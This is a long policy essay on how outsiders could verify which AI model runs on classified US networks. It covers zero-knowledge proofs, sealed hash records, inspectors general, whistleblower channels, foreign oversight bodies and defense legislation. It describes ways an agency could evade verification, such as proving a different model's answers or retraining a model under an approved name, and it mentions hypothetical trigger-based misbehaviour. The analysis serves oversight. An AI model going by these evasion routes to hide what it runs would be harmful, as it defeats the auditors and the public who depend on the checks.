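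*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the stand-in by proving random pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. The resulting tolerance is large enough that, at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, which is what Song designed the system to do. It is far too large to catch a government model that misbehaves only when a particular official's name comes up. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights already took 450 seconds.

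All these systems are designed for a checker who knows the question and the answer, as a customer would. On a classified network, both are usually classified. Engineers could extend the proofs to cover a sealed question and answer, which the lottery would require, but this would take more computation.

Outsiders could also supply the questions. A court-appointed expert might send in 500 unclassified requests, some plainly improper, and receive the answers with proofs that the committed model produced them. Without a clearance or access to the weights, she could then measure how often the model refuses. The agency would probably object that a list of the model's failures would reveal its vulnerabilities, which officials may classify. The agency could reduce the risk of exposing them by giving the answers only to the judge.

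Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore close to practical for occasional audits of medium-sized open-weight models, but far from practical for checking every answer from a frontier model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research workshop, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible "in coming years". In his design for verifying treaties, Cankaya prefers replay in an isolated room for now and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup in case they mature.

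### The precedent of secret surveillance orders

American courts have a similar problem with surveillance. When investigators want someone's email, a judge can order the company that stores it to hand it over, seal the order, and forbid the company to tell the customer. The seals are often meant to be temporary, but judges forget to lift them. In 2016 US law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. The public knows this only because Google chose to publish the figures.

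*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) describes a system that would let the public check this process without reading the orders. Judges, investigators and companies would each post cryptographic commitments to their actions on a public ledger that nobody could alter. They would add zero-knowledge proofs that the actions were consistent, for example that a request to a company followed from a judge's order. Courts could also post the date each seal expires, so that people would know when to ask for the document. According to MIT News, if a court then released an order, the public could be sure it was the correct, complete document.

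The courts could also calculate joint statistics, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times, without revealing any one judge's numbers. Tests showed that the methods were efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary, which has about 900 judges.

A year earlier, Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, proposed a related scheme for the court that handles foreign intelligence surveillance. The scheme's proofs would show that officials' recorded actions were consistent with rulings the public can't read. Goldwasser and Park wrote that it could run on Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single government controls.

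No court or agency appears to have adopted either design. Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose criticism of sealed orders inspired the 2018 system, told MIT CSAIL (2018) that he hoped court administrators would embrace the idea once the proof of concept became reality.

A version for AI would be fairly simple. The vendor would post a sealed hash of the model it delivered, and the agency would post a sealed hash of the model it runs. A zero-knowledge proof would show that both contain the same hash. This proof would take far less computation than proving that a model produced a given answer, because it involves a few short hashes instead of billions of weights. The public would learn that the agency's declared model matched the delivered one, but not which model it was.

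But the surveillance system involves outside companies that can check for a judge's approval, an advantage this one would lack. Frankle and colleagues describe a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures to keep eavesdropping on a love interest for about a year. The prosecutor needed a company's help, and with a public ledger, that company could have looked for the judge's commitment and found none. An agency that installs an unapproved model on its own server may need no judge or company, so nobody else would have a record that contradicted the agency's.

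### What the executive could still hide

Officials might object that even sealed values could reveal how often a model is updated. If a new value appeared only when the model changed, a foreign intelligence service could count the updates and might guess that a sudden burst followed the discovery of a flaw. Publishing a value every night, each made with a fresh random number, hides the updates because every value looks new even when the model is the same.

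The agency could also hide how many systems it has by publishing, say, 1,000 values a night in numbered slots and filling the unused slots with random numbers. It would have to seal a list at the start showing which system has which slot, so that it couldn't choose later which slot to claim for a system.

Officials have shown less concern about timing when the news suited them. In September, Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had been moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. Officials can more easily justify concealing a security fix than a change of vendor.

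The executive would still decide whether the public ever sees the committed record. A commitment makes a refusal to release the record obvious, but the refusal may have few consequences. The White House, for example, openly withheld all 30 records on its testing framework. A judge with a copy of the record and the random number used in the commitment could check the record against the commitment without the agency's help, though she might not be free to publish it.

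None of these methods would reveal an undeclared system. Song notes that a proof shows only that the provider possesses a valid computation, not which GPU performed which work. An agency could answer an analyst's question with one model, run the same question through the approved model afterward, and produce a proof for the second answer. The analyst could expose this by comparing the answer in the proof with the one she received, but few other people could.

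Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events, so they designed their system to encourage participants to report false entries. A published commitment would make such a report easier to substantiate. An administrator who knew that a different model had run that night could point to an official entry that the agency can no longer change, and a cleared inspector general could ask to see its contents.

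## Inspectors general and independent oversight bodies

Inspectors general already have much of the access that an outside inspector would have to negotiate for. They audit and investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Wilhelm, 2023), a primer updated in August 2026, counts 70 of them. For classified models, the most important are at the Pentagon, the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies. The NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and drone imagery, also have their own.

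Inspectors general and independent oversight bodies can only investigate, recommend changes and report to Congress. They cannot order an agency to change a model or switch it off.

### Opening a case and getting the records

Suppose an analyst notices that a model that summarizes intercepted messages has stopped refusing requests that lack a court order. She could report it to the Pentagon inspector general's hotline. Hotline complaints are one reason the office opens projects outside its annual plan, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 Oversight Plan* (2025). The office can also act on its own initiative, as it did when it began its evaluation of Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*.

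The inspector general's staff would then ask for the vendor's delivery record, the file supporting the authorization to operate, the server logs, and every recent version of the system prompt. A Pentagon instruction forbids any officer, employee or contractor to refuse such requests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info*. Only the secretary of defense can limit this access.

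The law is even more explicit for the inspector general who works under the DNI. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* bars agencies from withholding a record merely because it is classified or belongs to a compartment, which only people on a particular list may see. If the escort said that an undeclared rack of servers belonged to a program the inspector had no need to know about, he would have to give another reason or get the director to intervene.

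If an intelligence agency refuses anyway, its inspector general can't subpoena it. Under the U.S. Code, the CIA's inspector general must immediately tell the House and Senate intelligence committees if he has exhausted the alternatives and still can't get significant documents. He must also certify in each half-yearly report that he has had full and direct access, so the committees should be concerned if that certification is missing.

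Inspectors general can subpoena companies, and federal courts can enforce the subpoenas. An inspector general could subpoena OpenAI for the hash of the weights it delivered, then compare it with the hash of the weights on the server. The Pentagon's inspector general can also make a company's engineers testify, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. A vendor afraid to accuse its biggest customer of wrongdoing might welcome a subpoena, because it would have to answer.

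The statutes are less clear about what auditors may do with the machines. They grant access to records and "other material", which presumably includes weights and logs, but they don't mention shutting down a server to remove its drive or running an auditor's software on it. In practice, the auditors would need help from the administrators whose work they were checking.

After a review, the inspector general writes a report with recommendations, and the agency can reject the recommendations. The CIA's inspector general reports particularly serious problems to the director immediately, and the director has seven days to send that report to the intelligence committees. The chair or the senior minority member of either committee can also request any finished report. The minority's right to request reports is valuable when the president's party controls both committees.

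### How an agency head can stop an audit

Congress also gave the heads of the security agencies the power to stop an audit. The Secretary of Defense has this power under section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*.

| | Defense secretary | DNI and CIA director |
|---|---|---|
| What they can stop | Audits, investigations and subpoenas that need information on sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, some criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security | Any audit, inspection or investigation |
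| What they must determine | That stopping it is necessary to preserve national security interests | That stopping it is necessary to protect "vital" national security interests |
| First notice to Congress | From the inspector general, within 30 days | From the director, within 7 days |
| Reasons | From the secretary, within another 30 days | In the director's notice |

The secretary's list covers almost any serious audit of a model on a classified network. An auditor could not check how a model handles intercepted messages without seeing intelligence, or how it helps choose targets without seeing operational plans. The secretary can also let an audit continue but deny the inspector general the information needed for it.

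Congress gets an explanation when an audit is stopped, but it cannot veto the decision. At the Pentagon, the explanation can take 60 days, and by then the department might have replaced the model under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. A sealed nightly record of the model's hash would preserve some evidence until somebody could resume the audit.

Agency heads appear to have seldom used these powers. For *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009), GAO asked the inspectors general at seven agencies whose heads have such powers, including the Pentagon and the CIA. Only the Justice Department's inspector general reported a case. In January 1998 the attorney general delayed a report on the department's handling of allegations that linked the CIA and Nicaragua's Contra rebels to crack cocaine, because releasing it could have exposed an ongoing drug investigation.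 That investigation ended within months, and the inspector general published the report unchanged in July.

That record is encouraging, but it is 17 years old, and no later count seems to be public. Congress didn't create the current intelligence community inspector general until 2010, so GAO's count doesn't cover the DNI. The count also wouldn't include an audit that an inspector general never opened because he expected the secretary to stop it.

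An inspector general can also hold back a report without being ordered to. POGO's *Intelligence Official Cited for Unauthorized Disclosure to Congress* describes an unreleased draft report by the Pentagon inspector general's office, which said that Leon Panetta, by then the defense secretary, had mishandled secrets about the Osama bin Laden raid when he ran the CIA. An official gave the draft to congressional committees, and the inspector general later maintained that sharing it was prohibited. POGO is an advocacy group that campaigns for whistleblowers, but its account shows that a count of formal vetoes can miss reports that were held back.

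A more recent case is better evidence of independence. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) evaluated Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to share details of air strikes two to four hours before they happened. The evaluation required information about operational plans, so he could probably have stopped it, but apparently he didn't. Stopping it would have been awkward because the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, one from each party, had asked for it. The office concluded that he had put sensitive information at risk. However, he declined an interview, and that report's only recommendation was that Central Command's security office review its classification procedures.

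### Who can dismiss an inspector general

The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General* notes that the president may remove presidentially appointed inspectors general if he gives written notice. Since 2022, the law has required him to give Congress detailed, case-specific reasons 30 days in advance.

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general. That September, Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. But she refused to reinstate the eight, because Trump could have given Congress notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

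On this reasoning, the statute gives an inspector general about a month's warning at best, which is enough time to finish a draft and send it to the intelligence committees. But Trump fired the eight inspectors general without giving them the full month, and the court did not reinstate them.

Congress has restricted who can temporarily replace an intelligence inspector general who leaves. The deputy normally takes over. The president can choose someone else, but only from an inspector general's office, and in most cases the person must have worked in one for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. The president therefore can't immediately appoint a campaign aide, but can still search dozens of offices for someone he expects to be cooperative.

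The Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as inspector general of the intelligence community in October 2025 and Platte Moring as the Pentagon's that December. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026) opens with a message from Deputy Inspector General Kevin Gerrity, which suggests that the inspector general post was vacant.

### What they have examined so far

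No American inspector general appears to have reported publicly on which AI model was running on a classified network. The closest report is the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, which the Pentagon's and the agency's inspectors general finished in February 2026. The DoD Office of Inspector General (now the DoW Office of Inspector General) lists the report as classified, with no redacted version available. The public entry shows one recommendation, which is also classified.

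The NGA Office of Inspector General disclosed more, publishing a summary in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The two offices examined how well the agency had built Maven into its work and delivered it to military users. They found significant progress but no formal process for setting priorities among Maven's AI capabilities, and they recommended one. The summary does not mention hashes, model versions or tests of behavior.

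The classified version may cover more. But the NGA's part of Maven grew out of computer vision, which identifies objects in images and video, and the Pentagon's AI office took over the parts unrelated to imagery. The evaluation therefore probably didn't cover Claude or the other language models that people query through the Maven Smart System.

In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened another AI review, announced in the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). It will check what the department has done about unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports. Two are about quantum technologies. Two others, the Maven report and a 2023 report on how defense intelligence agencies use language-processing tools, are classified. The fifth, from November 2024, found that the Pentagon's AI office was late with its plan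 to carry out the department's AI strategy, as Smith (2024) reported in *CDAO AI Implementation Plan Called Into Question by DOD OIG*. Nothing public suggests that any of the five recommended checking a deployed model against a reference version.

Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* reports on a project to assess whether the NSA follows official guidance when it uses AI in signals intelligence, the interception of communications. The assessment could include models that summarize messages.

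AI otherwise seems to be a minor part of these offices' work. The other projects that the DoW Office of Inspector General announced between March and August 2026 cover subjects such as aerial tankers, corroding ships and airfield runways, and none appears to be about generative AI, though an evaluation announced in May of how Southern Command chooses targets might touch on it. The NGA's inspector general has also begun reviews of the agency's support for targeting and for combatant commands, but their objectives are classified.

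In September 2025 the NGA's inspector general issued an alert about unauthorized software on the agency's networks. This work wasn't about AI, but it may be the best template for a future check on AI models. Managers investigated how the software got there and drew up a plan to find any more. At the end of March 2026, the recommendation to remove the programs or put them through security review was still open. Auditors who can find an unapproved program can also find an unapproved model, at least if it has its own name and files. They would be less likely to notice a retrained version of an approved model under the old name, unless they compared hashes.

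Audits of civilian agencies suggest what inspectors might find on classified networks. Executive Gov (2026) reported that 73 of 82 AI uses at the Department of Agriculture had no authorization to operate. The Veterans Health Administration had no formal way to identify or track the risks of generative AI, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. MeriTalk reports that in December 2025 the Energy Department's inspector general found no department-wide framework for governing AI. That department owns Los Alamos, where OpenAI's o3 runs on a classified network. Classified networks probably have stricter controls than the Agriculture Department's systems, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

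Recommendations also need staff to carry them out. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which describes a GAO report.

### Do they have the technical staff?

A common objection is that these offices employ accountants and lawyers who lack the skills to examine a model with a trillion weights. The law partly supports this objection, since it requires an inspector general of the intelligence community to have demonstrated ability in accounting, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigations, and doesn't mention engineering. Wilhelm expects growing demand for reviews of technical programs and lists workforce skills among the issues for Congress.

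The NGA's inspector general issued three audit and evaluation reports in the six months to March 2026, two of them on the agency's financial accounts. Nearly all of the 39 recommendations came from those two. Congress requires the financial audit every year, but nobody has required an audit of the agency's AI models.

Inspectors general can borrow or hire expertise. The NGA's inspector general pays an outside accounting firm to do the yearly information security evaluation, which includes testing a selection of the agency's systems. The CIA's inspector general can request help from any federal agency, so could ask for engineers from Sandia or the Commerce Department's testing center. The intelligence community's inspector general can contract with private companies.

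An inspector general can hire individual consultants, but can't pay them more than the daily equivalent of the top basic salary for senior civil servants, a little over $600. A good AI engineer could earn several times that at a frontier company. Contracts with companies have no such cap, though the money must come from the office's budget.

No public report describes an inspector general's office hiring or borrowing specialists to examine a frontier model, so the objection that these offices lack expertise is fair for now, but it is less convincing as a reason not to try. Computing a hash and comparing it with the vendor's takes about as much skill as the security tests the accounting firms already do. Replaying old answers takes a few engineers and some GPUs. Searching for hidden triggers would be hardest for the offices, because it requires scarce specialists and perhaps the vendor's training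 data.

Security clearances could be a bigger obstacle to hiring than a lack of skilled candidates. The CIA's inspector general has the final word on whom he hires, but not on security decisions that belong to other parts of the agency. An engineer who accepts a job in his office could therefore wait months for a clearance from the agency she would help audit.

### How someone with classified information can report an abuse

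An audit often begins with somebody who has seen something. A person who works on a classified network can't take a suspicious system prompt to a newspaper without risking prison, so Congress created a legal route for "urgent concerns". At the CIA it works like this:

1. An employee, or somebody who works for a contractor, reports the concern to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, then sends it to the director.
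3. The director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, or doesn't pass it on accurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. She must first tell the director that she intends to, and must follow the director's instructions on how to do it securely.

Similar rules apply at the NSA, the NGA and the other defense intelligence agencies. They also cover contractors' employees, so a Palantir engineer who saw an administrator switch off a filter could use the same route.

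Urgent matters include serious abuses and violations of law in intelligence work, lies to Congress, and reprisals against people who report them, but not differences of opinion about policy. If an administrator deleted the sentence about court orders and officials then searched Americans' messages illegally, that would clearly qualify. But if the agency's lawyers had approved the change as a lawful use, the inspector general might decide that the employee who reported it merely disagreed with the policy.

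Complaints that go to Congress through an inspector general can be delayed, as happened in 2019 after an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general of the intelligence community found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Trump later dismissed the inspector general. In 2022 Congress changed the law so that, within the executive branch, only the inspector general decides whether a complaint is urgent.

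The other complaint, from May 2025, was about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. The acting inspector general did not find the allegation against her credible, which should have allowed the employee to go to the committees. According to press reports, congressional leaders did not see the complaint until February 2026, after a long dispute over the instructions for sharing such secret material. Gabbard's office denied obstructing the complaint. The law made Gabbard responsible for issuing those instructions, even though the complaint was about her, and set no deadline. Courts can't review what the director or the inspector general does under the procedure.

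A complainant may at least tell a committee member that she has made a submission and when she made it, so the committee knows to ask for it.

The law forbids reprisals, but employees may doubt that it will protect them. In September 2025, during the Signal investigation, Hegseth complained that people had turned the inspector general process into a weapon and ordered faster screening of complaints. Faster screening has some merit, since most contacts require no action. The NGA's office received 4,089 contacts in six months, of which 143 were actionable complaints or referrals. But a hurried screener could easily dismiss a report that a model has become slightly too helpful.

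### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on Americans' rights. It has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Its members and staff hold clearances and can examine classified programs, but the board can't stop a program.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had some influence. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no adequate legal basis and had contributed little to counterterrorism. Congress ended the program the following year. The board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in 2024, and it could have looked into AI in the same way it had looked into the phone records program.

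In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. This left one Republican, two short of the quorum the board needs to open new investigations or issue official reports. Two of the dismissed members, including the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, sued and won in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July while it considered the case. With Felten's removal, the board also lost most of its technical expertise. The staff can continue existing projects, but the board cannot open an investigation of a classified model until it regains a quorum.

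### Oversight bodies abroad

Some other democracies give their oversight bodies stronger powers or better protection. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada are useful comparisons because each has a body that can examine secret intelligence work but is not part of the agency it reviews.

| Body | Can it enter the systems? | Can it stop an operation? | Who can dismiss its members? |
|---|---|---|---|
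| US inspectors general | They can get records, but the agency head can stop an audit | No | The president, with 30 days' notice |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes, by law | Yes, by refusing a warrant | Both houses of Parliament, with a few exceptions |
| The Dutch review committee, CTIVD | Yes, directly | Yes, in some cyber operations | The government, only on grounds listed in law |
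| Canada's review agency, NSIRA | It can get almost any record | No | The government, only for cause |

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who works with a group of other judges. A minister's warrant for intelligence officers to intercept messages or hack a computer normally needs approval from one of these judges before it takes effect. The commissioner's inspectors also visit the agencies, which must give them documents and access to technical systems. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. Acting alone, the prime minister can dismiss the commissioner only in a few cases, such as a prison sentence or bankruptcy.

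If the United States had this system, a judge could refuse the warrant for collecting the messages that the model summarizes. But British agencies don't need a separate warrant each time they install a model or change its prompt. The judge can stop them from obtaining or keeping data, but would find out about an altered model only at a later inspection. A 2024 law also made it easier for the agencies to hold bulk data in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly so that they could train AI on it.

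Britain addresses the shortage of technical staff with a Technology Advisory Panel of outside scientists and engineers who advise the commissioner. The panel has published a guide to help public authorities judge whether a use of AI is proportionate, meaning that it intrudes on privacy no more than its purpose justifies. The guide helps an inspector ask good questions about a model, but she can't use it to check whether the approved model is the one running.

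In the Netherlands, one body approves the most intrusive intelligence operations in advance, and another, the review committee CTIVD, monitors how the two intelligence services carry them out. CTIVD's staff can search the services' systems directly. Most of its findings are only advisory under the general intelligence law. However, a temporary law in force since July 2024 lets CTIVD order a service to stop an operation and destroy the data in investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs. The ministers can appeal these orders to the country's highest administrative court.

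This is the strongest power of the three, and the appeal addresses the worry that an unelected watchdog might cripple an urgent operation. But the law covers surveillance powers and doesn't give CTIVD a general right to switch off a model. CTIVD's closest published work was a 2022 report on software that automatically searches open sources, including leaked data. The report found that Dutch law lacked adequate safeguards for such tools. CTIVD's staff could probably check a model's hash with the access they already have.

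Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is more like an inspector general for all the country's security agencies. It can see any information they hold except cabinet secrets, and its members serve fixed terms. It can't order an agency to stop an activity, and in its early annual reports it complained of slow and incomplete access at Canada's signals intelligence agency. NSIRA has also begun a review of how Canadian security agencies use and govern AI. Because it covers all the agencies, it can follow a model or its outputs from one to another, which an American inspector general responsible for a single agency can't easily do.

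Congress could copy features such as the Dutch staff's direct access or the British panel of scientists without much legal difficulty. Protection from dismissal would be harder to copy. The Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield executive officials from being fired by the president, so a watchdog who could halt a military system and whom the president could not remove would face an immediate constitutional challenge.

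## Congress and the courts

Congress can ban a model by law or refuse to fund it, and a judge can order an agency to stop using one. But neither can directly observe what runs on a classified network. They usually learn this from the executive branch or from someone inside it who is willing to talk.

### What committees can see

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because access comes with the office, but their staff do. The National Security Act requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The president must also ensure that the committees hear promptly of any illegal intelligence activity. When they report, officials may consider the need to protect sensitive sources and methods, which leaves them room to withhold details. For covert actions, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

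The Pentagon's most secret work happens in *special access programs*, which admit only people on a particular list. The Pentagon can't start one until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days, and it must report on existing programs every year by March 1. The secretary can leave sensitive information out of the report but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

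These rules apply to programs rather than to the models they use. If an existing program replaced Claude with Grok, or installed a copy of Grok trained to refuse less, the law wouldn't clearly require the Pentagon to tell anyone. A congressional committee can ask about such a change, but it has to suspect one first, and few of its cleared staff are engineers. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on technical questions, in 1995.

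Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, calls the use of AI in national security a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Secrecy hides national security work from the public, and within that work, the AI is hard for even its users to understand. A committee with perfect access would still not know why the model answered as it did. Deeks has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, by requiring high-level approval and notice to committees. That would make clear who was responsible, but a president who wanted an improper system would approve it, and the committees would have only the president's description of it.

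### The Government Accountability Office

GAO has cleared staff and a legal right to agency records. If an agency refuses a written request, it has 20 days to explain. GAO can then report the refusal to Congress and, after another 20 days, sue. GAO lost its best-known suit in 2002, when a judge ruled that it had no standing to sue for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force.

GAO can't sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In a 2011 directive, the director of national intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally not to give it information for reviews of their core work, which includes "analytical techniques". A model that summarizes intercepted messages probably counts as an analytical technique. GAO therefore has a poor chance of examining such a model, though it has a fair chance of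 examining one that schedules aircraft repairs.

### Money

Congress's strongest power is over money, since an agency can't lawfully run a model that Congress has forbidden it to pay for. A single sentence in a spending law could bar the Pentagon from running any AI model on a classified network unless an inspector had verified its hash within the previous 90 days.

Congress often withholds small sums to get information. The 2026 defense act held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon delivered, among other things, unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the Senate's defense bill for 2027, lists similar limits. One would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. Two others would restrict the travel money of Emil Michael, the under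 secretary for research and engineering.

A determined secretary can tolerate a travel limit. Cutting off the model itself would hurt much more, but lawmakers will hesitate to take a tool away from troops who are using it. Congress is in a much stronger position if the condition is already law before anyone discovers an abuse, because the president can veto a new restriction, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

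Congress also passes these laws late. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the 2027 defense spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

### What the 2026 defense act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets defense policy every year and usually carries the intelligence authorization act with it. The fiscal 2026 NDAA became law on December 18, 2025. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions. Two of them directly concern verification.

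Section 1533 deals with the Pentagon. It tells the secretary to set up a team, led by the department's chief AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the framework to include "procedures for testing artificial intelligence models", documentation of how developers made them, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. These are the deadlines:

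| Date | What the Pentagon must have done |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Named the offices that will lead on each kind of AI use |
| June 1, 2027 | Finished the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assessed all "major" AI systems |

The secretary must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the four steps, and the committees can use those briefings to ask which models are running where. But if the Pentagon replaces its models every two months, it could go through a dozen before the first assessments are due.

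A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or other departmental work, and its failure or compromise could be serious. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. An official who wanted to compile files on journalists would need perhaps a dozen users, so the assessment would not cover the system.

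Section 6603 covers the intelligence agencies. It extends the director of national intelligence's AI policies, "to the greatest extent possible", to models "generally available to the public and hosted in classified environments". A government edition such as Claude Gov isn't generally available to the public, so the agencies could argue that the extension doesn't apply to it, though the director's existing policies might cover it anyway.

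The same section requires testing standards for AI models in proportion to their risk, including benchmarks for safety and "lawfulness". The standards must cover common uses such as machine translation and recognizing objects in images. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must also set standards for a secure place to test models "prior to acquisition". The text that ETO AGORA reproduces includes no deadlines. The section doesn't authorize intelligence officials to tell a vendor to make a model favor a particular viewpoint, but it provides no way to detect whether they have done so.

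Neither section requires proof that the model in use is the one that was tested. An agency could test one model in January, install a different one in February and still comply with the text of both sections.

Other provisions are related but do not close this gap. Section 1513 orders a security framework for AI contractors that covers insider threats and tampering. Section 1532 restricts the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in defense contracts, with exceptions for research and critical missions, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. To enforce that restriction, someone has to determine which model a contractor is running. A hash would identify an unaltered copy of a DeepSeek model, but not one that the contractor had retrained and renamed.

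Section 1061 would be a good template for a better rule. It requires the Pentagon to send the defense committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, and details can go in a classified annex. With a similar notice for each new model on a classified network, Congress would know when to ask questions. Including the model's hash would make the notice even more useful.

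### What the 2027 bills would add

The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on July 14, according to MeriTalk, and senators withdrew the motion on July 23 (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* includes no compromise text, and there is no sign that either version had become law by early December.

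The most relevant House proposal is a registry in which the Pentagon would "track version history, performance, security status, and compliance" for AI on its shared platforms, including platforms at several levels of classification. The proposal appears in a May draft printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. MeriTalk reports that the committee kept the framework containing the registry when it approved the bill.

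A version history would be a big improvement on a product name, because an inspector could compare the entry for March 3 with the server. But the draft doesn't require the registry to contain hashes, or anyone outside the AI office to check it. The registry also covers only platforms that several parts of the department share. It excludes those that serve "a single program, system, or mission application", so a secret program with its own model would not appear in it.

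The registry is part of a plan to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which would put Hegseth's target into law. The AI office would have to report to Congress every year on how quickly it was deploying models, but not on how often the registry was wrong.

The same draft would set up a program for reporting AI incidents, including any in which a system "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". The word "approved" weakens this provision, because if the secretary had approved weaker guardrails, operating within them would not count as an incident under it.

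Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill would require the Pentagon to notify the House and Senate armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-risk AI, such as AI that supports lethal targeting or analyzes people in the United States. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment. The notice would have to summarize the testing and name the people responsible.

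Gillibrand's bill also lists the parts of a system that an administrator might tamper with, including model checkpoints, system prompts and safety filters. A vendor that discovered an "unauthorized alteration" of one of these would have 72 hours to tell the under secretary for research and engineering, and the secretary would have another seven days to tell the committees. This requirement would work well against an intruder or a rogue administrator, but it would probably not cover a change the secretary had ordered, since that change would be authorized. The notice before deployment applies to a category of AI, so the Pentagon could replace the model within a category without sending a new notice.

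Neither these House provisions nor Gillibrand's bill requires proof that the running model matches the tested one. Basumallik and colleagues describe no such requirement in the Senate committee's version either. Congress could add one to the House registry with a sentence or two requiring it to record the hash of every model, prompt and filter, and allowing an inspector who doesn't report to the AI office to compare those hashes with what is running on the machines.

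### Who can sue over a secret system

A federal judge can act only if the person bringing the case has *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Secrecy makes standing very hard to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that they thought let the government intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court rejected the case 5–4 because the challengers couldn't prove that interception was "certainly impending". A journalist who suspects that a model is compiling a file on her has the same problem, because only the agency knows whether the file exists.

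Taxpayers can't sue on the public's behalf. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer sued to make the CIA publish its spending, arguing that the Constitution requires a public account of government money. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue because his injury was no different from any other citizen's.

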